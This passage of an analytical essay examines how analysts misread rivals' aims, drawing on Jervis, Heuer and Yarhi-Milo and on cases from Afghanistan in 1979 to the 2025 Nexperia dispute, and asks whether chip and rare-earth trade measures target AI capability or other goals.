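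Jervis thought people could more easily keep their beliefs despite contrary information if it came bit by bit, because they could explain away each piece or make a small exception for it. Chip measures usually come bit by bit. An analyst who is sure that a state cares only about territory can attribute one licence rule to lobbying and a customs delay six months later to incompetence, and never consider them together. An analyst who is sure that the state cares only about AI can explain away contrary evidence in the same way.

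Gathering more information may not help analysts judge a rival's aims. In an experiment that Heuer describes, eight experienced racing handicappers predicted the results of 40 past races four times, using first 5, then 10, 20 and 40 facts about each horse, which they chose from a list of 88. Their average accuracy stayed the same, while their confidence rose steadily. With five facts they were about as accurate as they thought, and with more they were overconfident. Heuer concluded that extra detail seldom improves a judgment unless it changes the analyst's view of which factors matter, or reveals a change in a factor that does. An analyst who knows every step in the production of AI memory knows a lot about what a ban will do, but that knowledge is only modest help in working out why a government imposed it.

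### Assuming that the rival thinks alike

Mirror-imaging means filling gaps in what you know about a rival by assuming that it sees the world and ranks its goals as you do. In 1977 American intelligence agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many officials, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed it because they could see no enemy on whom South Africa could usefully drop a bomb. American analysts made a related mistake before India's nuclear tests of 1998. The new Indian government had campaigned partly on a promise to add nuclear weapons to its arsenal, but most analysts took this for campaign rhetoric and assumed that the threat of American sanctions would hold India back. They overestimated both American influence and how much India's leaders would mind the sanctions.

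In disputes over chips, mirror-imaging can push an analyst towards an AI explanation. Someone who believes that AI will decide which country dominates the century may assume that Beijing believes this too and plans accordingly. American officials have restricted chips to slow China's AI, so when China restricts a metal they may assume it is trying to slow theirs. An analyst who thinks it absurd to wreck a profitable trade over an island may conclude that a blockade must have some hidden technological purpose. Heuer accepted that analysts sometimes have nothing better to go on than what they would do themselves, but he thought they should then put little confidence in the result.

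### What leaders notice and what intelligence services count

The evidence for these tendencies comes largely from laboratory work and scattered historical examples. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) used about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to test three theories of how governments judge a rival's intentions. The first holds that observers look at the rival's costly actions, such as joining a treaty or invading a neighbour, and the second that they look at its military strength. Her own theory, the selective attention thesis, holds that leaders rely on their own theories and on vivid experiences, above all meetings with the other side's leaders, while intelligence services rely on what they are organised to measure, which is usually weapons.

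She studied how the Carter administration and the second Reagan administration judged the Soviet Union, and how the British judged Nazi Germany. For each case, she checked whether judgments changed when each theory implied they would, and what reasons people gave in their own papers.

In 1978 Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia drive out a Somali army. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had distrusted the Soviet Union more than his colleagues did from the start, and he saw the intervention as part of a larger design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was exploiting an opportunity. Carter agreed with Vance, though he grew more wary, and he decided the Soviets were expansionist only when they invaded Afghanistan at the end of 1979. All three rarely cited the Soviet military build-up as a reason for their views, whereas the intelligence agencies based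 their estimates on it. The agencies disagreed about Soviet aims, and those that thought Soviet forces were stronger expected more aggression.

In the late 1980s, American officials relied on different evidence to judge Soviet aims and reached different conclusions. By mid-1988, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had concluded that those aims had changed. They had major Soviet concessions to go on, including a treaty that cut Soviet missiles, but Reagan also gave weight to his liking for Mikhail Gorbachev, whom he had met at four summits. He was impressed when people whose names he had given Gorbachev began to receive permits to leave the Soviet Union, though this was a small concession. Caspar Weinberger, who was defence secretary for much of the period and met Gorbachev far less, did not change his mind. The intelligence agencies, still looking mainly at weapons, did not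 revise their estimate of Soviet goals until mid-1989.

Personal impressions helped Reagan but misled the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler could be relied on to keep his word. He kept trusting Hitler's private assurances until German troops marched into Prague six months later.

Yarhi-Milo found strong support for her thesis and mixed support for the other two. She studied only observers in Western democracies, because other states' records are too thin, and she did not ask whether their judgments were right. She also asked how far they thought a rival would go, rather than why it wanted to. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". Yarhi-Milo's finding seems likely to apply to motives too, but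 that is an inference. If it does, an agency that counts landing ships will tend to see preparations for an invasion, and one that tracks AI chips will tend to see an attempt to cut off compute.

### How a signal can drive observers apart

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) found that costly signals widened disagreement among observers, although in theory they should narrow it. Its two survey experiments on the American public were set around the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Hawks, who distrust rivals and favour toughness, and doves, who favour cooperation, responded differently to the same signals. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to become more trusting. The respondents were members of the public, but outlook also divided the Israeli politicians in the Knesset experiment.

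The same gesture can push two analysts' opinions further apart if they disagree about how likely an insincere state is to make it. Suppose a state gives up a profitable restriction on memory chips to show that it isn't trying to slow a rival's AI. Before the gesture, a trusting analyst put the probability that the state is sincere at 80%, and a wary one put it at 20%. If both think a sincere state is four times as likely as an insincere one to make the gesture, the trusting analyst moves to 94% and the wary one to 50%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 44. But if the wary analyst thinks an insincere state would be just as likely to make the gesture, as a ruse, that analyst stays at 20% while the trusting one still moves to 94%, and the gap grows to 74 points.

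An analyst who distrusts a rival's conciliatory gesture isn't necessarily being unreasonable, since two analysts may honestly disagree about what an insincere state would gain by faking it. But people are tempted to choose whichever answer lets them keep the opinion they already had. They could detect this bias by asking how much the state would have to give up before they stopped believing the gesture was fake, but they rarely ask themselves that.

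### Two opposite biases about AI

People's work affects what they see. Jervis cites an experiment in which business executives from sales, accounting and production read the same description of a company and said what would be best for the firm as a whole. Their answers heavily reflected their own departments. In another, advanced students of police administration saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did.

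The biases described above all push people who work on AI toward seeing AI behind every move on chips. They think about compute all day, they know which products a restriction will hurt, and many of them believe that nothing matters more than who builds the most capable systems. They also often work for the companies that are harmed. They can always list restrictions that followed some event in the AI race, but such a list is poor evidence. Heuer describes a test in which nurses looked at 100 cards, each giving a patient's symptoms and diagnosis. In one set, a certain symptom and a certain disease appeared together on 25 cards, and 18 of the 19 people tested thought the two were related, even though the disease was just as common without the symptom. To know whether restrictions follow AI events, an analyst also has to count the restrictions that followed no AI event and the AI events that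 no restriction followed.

Specialists on Taiwan or Chinese politics are likely to err the other way. They have watched many crises over the island that had nothing to do with chips. The theory that Beijing acts for the sake of sovereignty has explained seventy years of events, so it is hard to give up and will seem to explain the next event too. Specialists can also adopt the outlook of the people they study. During the 1969 border clashes between the Soviet Union and China, the CIA's Soviet specialists tended to blame Chinese provocation and accept Moscow's account of the border, while its China specialists blamed the Russians. Similarly, a specialist who has read decades of speeches about sovereignty may too readily believe an official statement that a quarantine is about sovereignty.

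Observers tend to attribute a rival's behaviour to its nature and overlook the pressures it is under. Heuer expected people who know the country to make this error less. An AI researcher may not know about a budget dispute or party congress that a China specialist would think of at once. The idea that AI researchers and regional specialists differ in these ways is inferred from older work on other professions, but it is a prudent assumption when reading either group.

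### American chip controls as seen from Beijing

The same biases can affect how China reads American policy. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing China. The next month Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, described the chip controls as narrow security measures and denied that they were a "technology blockade".

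In 2013, long before the chip controls, Yarhi-Milo quoted an account in which Beijing regarded recent American policies as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". Chinese officials who already believed this would have interpreted almost any chip restriction the same way. American officials knew they had tried to keep the controls narrow and may have expected this to be obvious. According to Jervis, governments that are not hiding their intentions tend to assume that others perceive those intentions accurately.

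Still, Beijing had some grounds for its reading. Sullivan had said in September 2022 that in certain technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", which is a goal about relative power as well as military security. The two governments were also partly answering different questions, the Americans what the controls covered and the Chinese why Washington wanted them, so both could have been largely right.

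Xi's speech is weak evidence of what he privately thinks, since blaming foreigners for economic trouble is useful at home. China's spending on its own chip industry is better evidence of how seriously Beijing takes its dependence, because it is expensive. But the national fund that pays for much of it dates from 2014, and a government would want such a fund whether it feared for its AI, its army or its growth, so the spending doesn't show which of these fears is behind it. If Beijing thinks the controls are meant to hold back its whole economy, it may retaliate with a metals ban to defend that economy. An American who sees the ban as a move in the AI race is assuming that both sides understand the dispute in the same way.

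### Observers who are biased and right

An analyst accused of bias can fairly reply that biased people are often right. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, was more hostile to Germany than most of his colleagues, and by mid-1934 he had concluded that Hitler was determined to change the map of eastern Europe. Jervis observed that Winston Churchill fitted ambiguous evidence about the Nazis into his own theory much as Chamberlain did, but Churchill's theory happened to be correct. But British diplomats with the same suspicious habits had overestimated German aggressiveness in the years before the First World War.

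A biased analyst may still be right, but would probably have given the same opinion either way, so the opinion is less useful as evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five chip restrictions is aimed at AI. An AI researcher says AI is the target in about 95% of the cases where it is and 60% of the cases where it isn't, so the researcher's opinion that AI is the target raises the probability only from 20% to 28%. A Taiwan specialist says AI is the target in about 30% of the cases where it is and 2% of the cases where it isn't. The specialist misses most of the real cases, but the same opinion from the specialist raises the probability to 79%. An opinion that goes against the speaker's usual leaning deserves more weight than one that follows it.

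Either side can accuse the other of bias. The specialist can say that the researcher sees AI everywhere, and the researcher can reply that the specialist still thinks as if it were 1996, but neither accusation helps explain why a particular ship stopped a particular cargo. Formal methods can reduce these biases, but analysts still need evidence that fits one explanation but not the other.

Such evidence may be slow to arrive. Jervis noted that as long as Hitler demanded only areas where Germans lived, his actions fitted both the theory that he wanted to unite all Germans and the theory that his ambitions had no limit. When he took the Czech lands in March 1939, the first theory could no longer explain his actions, and Chamberlain gave it up within days. Jervis wondered what would have happened if Hitler had left Czechoslovakia alone for a while and first made demands on Poland like those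 he made that summer. Both theories would still have fitted, and Britain might have misjudged him for longer.

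## What have past mistakes about a rival's aims looked like?

For a few old crises, historians can now compare what observers thought a rival wanted with what its leaders told each other in private. This is difficult even with good records. Yarhi-Milo left the comparison out of her study of the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany because she would first have had to establish what their leaders believed their own intentions to be. But archives, captured documents and official inquiries make a rough comparison possible for Afghanistan in 1979 and Iraq in 2003. They leave more doubt about a nuclear scare in 1983 and the Cuban missile crisis. In each case it helps to ask what observers saw, what aim they inferred, what later evidence revealed, and which facts available at the time could have shown which explanation was right.

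### Afghanistan, 1979

In December 1979 the Soviet Union sent about 100,000 troops into Afghanistan, where a communist party had seized power the year before and was struggling against a rural rebellion. Soviet special forces killed the country's president, Hafizullah Amin, who was himself a communist.

When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, officials in Washington saw its largest military action since 1945. Afghanistan borders Iran, where a revolution had just cost the United States a major ally. Brzezinski told Carter that Moscow had an "age-long dream" of direct access to the Indian Ocean. Carter believed the invasion endangered the oil fields of the Persian Gulf, and in 1980 he threatened war if the Soviets attacked there. His administration also restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union and greatly expanded secret aid to the Afghan guerrillas.

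The Soviet papers contain little to support the oil theory. In March 1979, part of an Afghan army division went over to the rebels. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, leaned towards sending troops, then decided against it the next day. The KGB chief, Yuri Andropov, argued that only Soviet bayonets could save the Afghan government. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked what Moscow would gain from a country of "inconsequential weight in international affairs". Over the following months, Moscow refused repeated Afghan requests for paratroopers and helicopter crews. Gibbs (2006), in *Reassessing Soviet Motives for Invading Afghanistan*, searched the two main collections of translated Soviet documents and found nothing to suggest that the leaders saw any offensive value in the country.

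Soviet leaders changed their minds because of Amin. In October he had his predecessor murdered, a month after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had embraced the man in Moscow. On 27 October Amin spent forty minutes alone with the acting American chargé d'affaires, Archer Blood. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Soviet officials soon suspected that Amin was about to change sides. On 8 December Andropov and the defence minister warned Brezhnev that the United States might put short-range missiles in Afghanistan, and four days later the Politburo approved the intervention without debate. In an earlier account, the National Security Archive (2012) attributed the intervention to "mission creep", meaning that Moscow was drawn in step by step.

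These records have gaps. A small group made the decision in December, and the most important memo survives only because a former ambassador copied it out in the archive. Oil doesn't appear in the December record, but that is weaker evidence about the motive than its absence from the long debates in March. A Soviet army in Afghanistan could also have threatened the Gulf later, whatever the reason for the invasion, so Carter's warning may have been sensible even though he was probably wrong about the motive.

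American officials already had evidence that pointed away from oil. In July 1979 the embassy in Kabul reported that Moscow was looking for a political way to save the regime, and that its envoy might be on a "mission impossible". Carter knew that he had authorised secret aid to the rebels that same month. Blood's cable mentioned that his call on Amin had led the evening news in Kabul, but he doesn't seem to have considered how that would look in Moscow. If Moscow wanted Afghanistan as a stepping stone to the Gulf, it already had a friendly government there, so it had little reason to kill the president unless he was the problem. Shortly after the invasion, without access to the Soviet archives, the diplomat George Kennan concluded that the impulse behind it was defensive.

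### How often do states fight for oil?

*The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), by the political scientist Emily Meierding, is the best available check on how often people wrongly blame conflicts on a valuable resource nearby. From a standard data set of military threats, shows of force and clashes between states, Meierding picked out more than 600 disputes between 1912 and 2010 over territory that had oil or gas or was thought to have it. Her sample was therefore not limited to wars famous for being about oil. She then examined what the governments involved had been trying to achieve, and found no classic oil wars, her term for severe conflicts that a state starts mainly to get hold of oil.

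Many of the disputes had nothing to do with oil. Others were about oil but stayed small, such as naval patrols harassing a drilling ship. Some states seized oil fields during wars that had begun for other reasons, as Japan did in the Dutch East Indies in 1942. Meierding's explanation is that oil is rarely worth conquering, because the invader has to hold hostile territory, withstand international retaliation and find companies willing to invest there.

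Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is the hardest case for her. She argues that Saddam Hussein wanted Kuwait's oil money mainly because he thought the United States was trying to bring him down. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the section on Saddam's aims in the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, gives this some support. The group, which searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that his belief that Washington was out to get him had encouraged the attack on Kuwait.

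Critics reply that Meierding defines an oil war too narrowly. In *Fueling the Fire* (2013), Jeff Colgan, another political scientist, listed eight ways oil leads to war, and seizing it is only one of them. For example, oil income can let a revolutionary leader take risks that would ruin a poorer government, and states may fight over who will dominate the oil market. He linked between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973 to at least one of the eight. Meierding's method is also hard to apply because it requires judging each government's motive, which is disputed in cases like Kuwait.

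Both could be right, because Meierding asks whether oil was the main prize and Colgan asks whether it helped cause the war. Meierding's result is a good reason to doubt claims that a state is invading to take a resource. It carries less weight when a state might only want to deny the resource to its rival, because that state can ignore most of the obstacles she describes.

### Iraq before 2003

Iraqi officials spent years hiding information from United Nations weapons inspectors, and in 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with them. Its government was also buying chemicals and equipment with both civilian and military uses. American intelligence agencies concluded "with high confidence" that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons, and the United States invaded in March 2003, largely on the basis of that conclusion. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005)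 found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgments about these weapons. The analysts believed what they wrote, and the report found no sign that they had distorted the evidence to please anyone.

Iraq had essentially no weapons of mass destruction left after 1991. Saddam wanted to end the sanctions while keeping the ability to make such weapons again later, mainly because of Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s. Officials told the Iraq Survey Group that he did not see the United States as a natural adversary in the same way and thought an American invasion unlikely. Charles Duelfer, who led the group, testified in 2004 that Saddam said he had tried to deter Iran by deliberately leaving it unclear whether he had the weapons, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organisation. RFE/RL reported that many senior Iraqi officers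 were themselves unsure until late 2002. According to CBS News, Saddam also assumed that the CIA was good enough to discover the truth and that Washington would then lift the sanctions.

On this account, Saddam wanted Iran to believe one thing and the Americans another. American analysts saw only the concealment and assumed it was aimed at them. But the evidence for a deliberate bluff comes largely from prisoners, some of whom expected to stand trial, and from Saddam himself. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used captured Iraqi records for *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), is sceptical that he was bluffing. She argues that Iraq's leaders feared each admission of past cheating would bring more punishment than reward, and that they had trouble getting their own officials to cooperate with the inspectors.

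Before the war, several informants told American intelligence that Iraq had no such weapons. One added that Iraq would never admit it, because doing so would be suicide in the Middle East. His remark gave analysts another explanation for Saddam's behavior and told them which audience he had in mind. But intelligence officers tended to treat reports like these as disinformation. The commission found that in 12 years the agencies hadn't produced a single analysis of whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons, to escape sanctions or for any other reason. The senior intelligence officer for the region said it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as an exercise in arguing the other side.

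Iraq also made some clumsy but genuine attempts at openness. According to extracts that Time published from a CIA review, these only seemed to confirm that Iraq could conceal evidence. So analysts were treating obstruction as a sign of weapons and cooperation as a sign of better concealment. That reasoning is unsound, because if obstruction makes weapons more probable, its absence must make them at least slightly less probable.

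The commission thought it understandable that analysts missed the truth, since most other intelligence services and many of Saddam's own generals had got it wrong too. It faulted them for never considering the possibility. In a separate review that the CIA published, a group led by former CIA official Richard Kerr found that the analysis had relied on information from before late 1998 and almost entirely on technical evidence. Mark Lowenthal, a senior CIA official at the time, told AFCEA, a military communications and intelligence association, that analysts had thought of Iraq "as a bunch of weapons systems" and neglected the country as a whole.

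### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its commanders practised nuclear launch procedures. That year some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads, and the exercise followed a larger one in which 19,000 American soldiers were flown to Europe under radio silence. The Soviet Union and its allies reacted more strongly than they had to any previous NATO exercise. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, grounded nearly all their other military aircraft for a week, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015, *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*).

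Soviet leaders may have feared that NATO would use its 1983 Able Archer exercise as cover for a real attack. Or they may have been pretending to be afraid, to turn Western voters against the American missiles about to arrive in Europe. In May 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet talk of war was propaganda and that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. They argued in part that Moscow had raised the readiness of only some of its air units, and would have done more if it had expected an attack. This kind of argument was sensible because it compared what a frightened government would do with what an unfrightened one would.

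But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers that reviewed the affair in 1990, criticized the analysts for never specifying what defensive preparations they would expect from a frightened Soviet Union, which left them no standard for judging a partial alert. The board also objected that they had explained each Soviet action separately, with an ordinary military or political reason. It had little doubt that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried". It thought the agencies had made a grave error in assuming that, because Americans knew they wouldn't start a war, Soviet leaders knew it too.

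The board had information that the analysts of 1984 had lacked, much of it from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for Britain and escaped to the West in 1985. He described Operation RYaN, which required KGB officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. The Soviets also fed about 40,000 military, political and economic factors into a computer model, which by 1984 put Soviet power at only 45% of American power. An intelligence service that orders its officers to look for preparations for war is likely to receive reports of them, and Gordievsky said the reports from London had reinforced the fears in Moscow.

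The Soviet side of the story is still disputed. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argues from the archives of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, that the exercise did not bring the two sides close to war. He added in War on the Rocks that American intelligence reports cannot settle what the other side believed. The National Security Archive (2018) disagrees, saying that high-ranking Soviet officials feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees". One of its documents is a speech in which Andropov warned of a real risk of war. But he gave it as head of the KGB, a job he left in 1982, before the exercise, so it is better evidence of a general fear than of his reaction to this exercise. The US State Department's historians wrote in an *Editorial Note* on the scare that the reason for the Soviet response "remains unclear".

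The secrecy of the preparations might have helped analysts at the time. A government that wants to frighten foreign voters needs them to see its alarm, but the Soviets grounded their aircraft in secret, and Western intelligence took about a week to notice. This secrecy counts against the propaganda theory, at least for the air alert. It doesn't show that the leaders were afraid, since cautious generals could have ordered the same steps on their own authority. The most alarming intelligence also came late, in an American report of 2 December that Soviet air units had been preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the air force intelligence chief who had advised against raising the American alert in Europe, later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known this.

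In January 1984, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, thought Soviet leaders were very nervous that the military balance would turn against them within five to ten years, but not especially nervous about a war in the near future. A government with that fear might behave much like one that expects an attack soon, but a promise not to attack soon would do little to calm it.

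### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba, within range of Washington. Kennedy and his advisers couldn't work out why Khrushchev had taken such a risk. Many of them suspected that he meant to trade the missiles for West Berlin, which the Soviets had been trying to force the Western powers to leave, or to use them to deter an American response there. At one point Kennedy compared the move to the United States suddenly putting missiles in Turkey, and an adviser reminded him that the United States had already done so.

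Khrushchev later wrote that he had put missiles in Cuba to protect it from an American invasion. He had reason to expect one, since the CIA had organised a failed landing by Cuban exiles in 1961. He also admitted that the missiles would have helped even out the nuclear balance, at a time when the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach America from its own territory. Both ideas appear in notes of a Soviet leadership meeting in May 1962, which begin with how to help Cuba survive and also record that placing the missiles there would be "an offensive policy".

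Historians disagree about how much each Soviet aim mattered in the Cuban missile crisis, and some have changed their view. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali stressed the defence of Cuba in their 1997 history of the crisis. In 2006, after working through more Soviet records, they gave more weight to the nuclear balance and Berlin.

Better reasoning in October 1962 might not have settled why Khrushchev was putting missiles in Cuba. A government that only wanted to protect Cuba could have signed a public defence treaty and sent troops, so long-range missiles suggested a larger purpose. But nuclear missiles are also the strongest protection a small island can have. The secrecy looked like evidence of aggression, because a deterrent can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. But Khrushchev intended to announce the missiles once they were ready, and whatever his aim, he had a reason to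 hide them until then, since the Americans might have stopped him.

Kennedy and Khrushchev still reached a settlement in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove the American missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev took his missiles home. The terms gave Khrushchev something whether he cared about Cuba or the nuclear balance, so Kennedy did not need to know which mattered more to him. But Khrushchev's acceptance is poor evidence of his original aims, because by then he was also trying to avoid a nuclear war.

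### Why the record contains so many failures

Governments hold inquiries when something has gone badly wrong, so someone who learned about intelligence only from the resulting reports would think that analysts hardly ever judge a rival correctly. American agencies judged Libya's weapons programmes much better than Iraq's, but the WMD Commission's chapter on Libya takes up 16 pages and its chapter on Iraq more than 200. Some of the imbalance is reasonable, since a mistake that leads to a war deserves a long report.

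Even on Iraq, the agencies got some important things right. *Sometimes the CIA is Right*, a commentary in The National Interest on the prewar assessments, criticizes politicians of both parties for preferring to forget the judgments about what would happen after an invasion, because those judgments reflected badly on their own votes. The National Security Archive's *White House Ignored CIA Warnings on Iraq* (2005) draws on the review by Kerr's group, which also found that the postwar projections had "little or no impact" on policy discussions.

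War also affects which mistakes come to light. Americans learned what Saddam had been doing because they captured his ministers and his files. If the United States had kept the sanctions instead of invading in 2003, US intelligence agencies might still believe that he had hidden weapons, and nobody would have counted that as a failure. Likewise, if a government wrongly blames a metals ban on AI rivalry and the two sides later make a trade deal, it will probably never discover its mistake.

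Afghanistan, Iraq, Able Archer and Cuba are famous because people misjudged them or still argue about them. They help show how mistakes happen, but the share of errors among them can't be used to estimate how often analysts are wrong in general. Meierding's list of disputes is better suited to that kind of question because she included quiet disputes that nobody remembers. A count like hers can serve as a starting estimate for a new case.

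### Ukraine, 2022

The French intelligence services doubted that Russia would launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 because they judged the invasion by what it would be worth to them, not to Vladimir Putin. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, explained afterwards that they had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia a monstrous amount and that Putin had other options. American intelligence predicted the invasion correctly. In early December 2021, officials told the *Washington Post* that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in the new year. On 18 February 2022, President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack, and the invasion began six days later.

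The Americans could see much of the evidence they needed to judge Russia's aims. Russia had massed troops and armour near Ukraine's border, and in late January Reuters reported that it had also moved supplies of blood for the wounded. Blood spoils quickly, and an army that is only trying to frighten its neighbour has little use for it, so this was much better evidence of a planned attack than the movement of tanks. The American prediction of an invasion was also easy to check, because the invasion itself showed who had been right.

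But the blood supplies didn't show why Putin wanted to invade. The political scientist John Mearsheimer blames the expansion of NATO. Others point to Putin's essay of July 2021, in which he claimed that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, or argue that he feared the example a democratic Ukraine would set for Russians. Each of these motives would have required much the same troops, fuel and field hospitals, and he may have had more than one. Analysts who were right about the attack can therefore still disagree about its cause.

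In December 2021 Russia published draft treaties demanding that NATO admit no new members and pull its forces back from eastern Europe. Washington and its allies refused the main terms, so we don't know whether accepting them would have prevented the war. In spring 2022 negotiators in Istanbul discussed an agreement that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO, but the talks broke down, and analysts still argue about whether Moscow would have settled for that.

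## What do trade and export measures on chips reveal about their aims?

Restrictions on the chip trade usually leave better evidence of motive than an invasion does. Governments tend to publish a list of what they are restricting, and they often lift or pause the restrictions as part of a later deal, so outsiders can compare the terms of the deal with the reasons the government first gave.

Comparing five features across cases can help reveal what these measures aim at. The items and technical thresholds are evidence of what the drafters wanted to restrict, and the exemptions are evidence of whom they wanted to spare. The timing may point to a provocation, though officials sometimes hold a finished rule until a convenient moment. Any demand shows what the government would accept in return for ending the measure. What ended the measure is often the most informative feature, because by then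 the government has either got something, given up or found that its targets could manage without the goods. These features can conflict. For example, a measure may cover a list of products that looks like an attack on AI, yet end when a tariff comes down.

### The embargo that may not have happened

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese customs officers were holding up rare earths bound for Japan, and newspapers reported an embargo, which China's commerce ministry denied. Japanese prosecutors released the captain on 24 September, but traders continued to complain of delays until November.

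If Beijing did order an embargo, it published no text and could deny the order. Analysts have no product list or exemptions to study, so they have to look for evidence of the embargo in trade figures. When the researchers Amy King and Shiro Armstrong went through Japanese customs data port by port in 2013, they found no uniform drop in rare-earth imports after the collision. A slowdown of a few weeks might not show in monthly totals, since cargoes already at sea would have kept arriving. China had also cut its export quota for the year by about 40% in July, two months before the collision, which was another reason for rare earths to be scarce that autumn.

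Those quotas had a different purpose from any embargo. They applied to every country, and they gave manufacturers inside China cheaper supplies than their foreign competitors could get. China defended them as conservation measures. The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged them at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which ruled against China in 2014, and China dropped the quotas the following year. If a Japanese buyer couldn't get dysprosium in October 2010, the cause might have been the dispute over islands, China's industrial policy, or both.

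The trade data don't justify the common claim that the 2010 embargo proves China uses rare earths as a weapon. The episode is still useful for judging later cases. Japanese firms and officials found it quite believable that China would restrict rare earths over a fishing boat, at a time when hardly anyone outside a few laboratories cared about chips for AI. A restriction on the same metals fifteen years later can therefore be explained without AI.

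### Three chemicals and a court ruling

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that exporters would need a separate licence for every shipment of three materials to South Korea, a process that could take up to 90 days. The materials were hydrogen fluoride, used to etch and clean wafers; photoresist for EUV lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, used in flexible screens. Japan made most of the world's supply of all three. In August it also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners.

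Japanese officials justified this on security grounds. They said that South Korea's export controls were lax and that sensitive goods had been handled improperly, and hydrogen fluoride can be used to make nerve agents. South Koreans attributed it to a late 2018 ruling in which their Supreme Court ordered two Japanese companies to compensate Koreans forced to work for them during Japan's colonial rule. Tokyo considered the ruling a breach of the 1965 treaty that had settled such claims. Japan's trade minister, Hiroshige Seko, supported the South Korean reading without quite admitting it. He said the background to the decision included Seoul's failure to offer a satisfactory solution to the labour issue before a summit at the end of June.

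Japan restricted exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea because losing them would hurt South Korea. The items alone would suggest that the measure was aimed at leading-edge chips, since they included the photoresist needed for EUV, which Samsung was just starting to use to make chips. But Japan put no new restriction on the same chemicals going to Taiwan, where TSMC was Samsung's main competitor in EUV. A government trying to hold back advanced chipmaking in general would hardly have left TSMC alone, and Japan had no chipmakers of its own at that level to help. Japan began approving licences in August 2019, and South Korean chip production never stopped.

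The way Japan's restrictions ended is better evidence for choosing between the two explanations than anything said in 2019. South Korea tightened its export-control law and enlarged the responsible office in the first half of 2020, then asked Japan to lift the restrictions, but Japan didn't. On 6 March 2023, the South Korean government announced that a Korean foundation would pay the forced labourers so that the Japanese companies would not have to. Ten days later, at a summit in Tokyo, Japan agreed to lift the controls on the three chemicals and South Korea agreed to withdraw its WTO complaint. Japan restored South Korea to its trusted list in July. Japanese officials credited improvements in South Korean export controls. Those improvements were real, but South Korea had made them almost three years earlier, which would have been the natural time to lift the restrictions if security had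 been the only reason for them.

### Cheap chips for cars

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other cheap, simple chips that cars use by the hundred. AI developers do not depend on these chips as they depend on HBM. In December 2024 the United States put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on its Entity List, which names firms to which exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence. On 29 September 2025 it extended the same restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would have included Nexperia. This extension is known as the affiliates rule or 50% rule.

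The next day, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to take power over the company's major decisions, and an Amsterdam court soon suspended its Chinese chief executive. The ministry cited serious failings in his management and a fear that Europe would lose its know-how and its supply of such chips. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that he would probably have to go for Nexperia to avoid the American restrictions.

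China responded on 4 October by barring exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of the company's products. Within weeks carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America were warning of stoppages, and Honda cut production. At the end of October Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. China then began exempting Nexperia chips for civilian use from its ban, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters and Chinese plant remained in dispute, each accusing the other of cutting off supplies, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation.

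Neither government was targeting AI capability, and the emergency was about cars. The Nexperia affair can still be linked indirectly to AI competition, because the American package that listed Wingtech in December 2024 also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. But each step in between weakens the link. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Washington would not have listed Wingtech without the AI race, and a 60% chance that the Dutch would have left Nexperia alone without the American restrictions. The chance that the AI race made the difference by this route is then 30%.

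### The American controls

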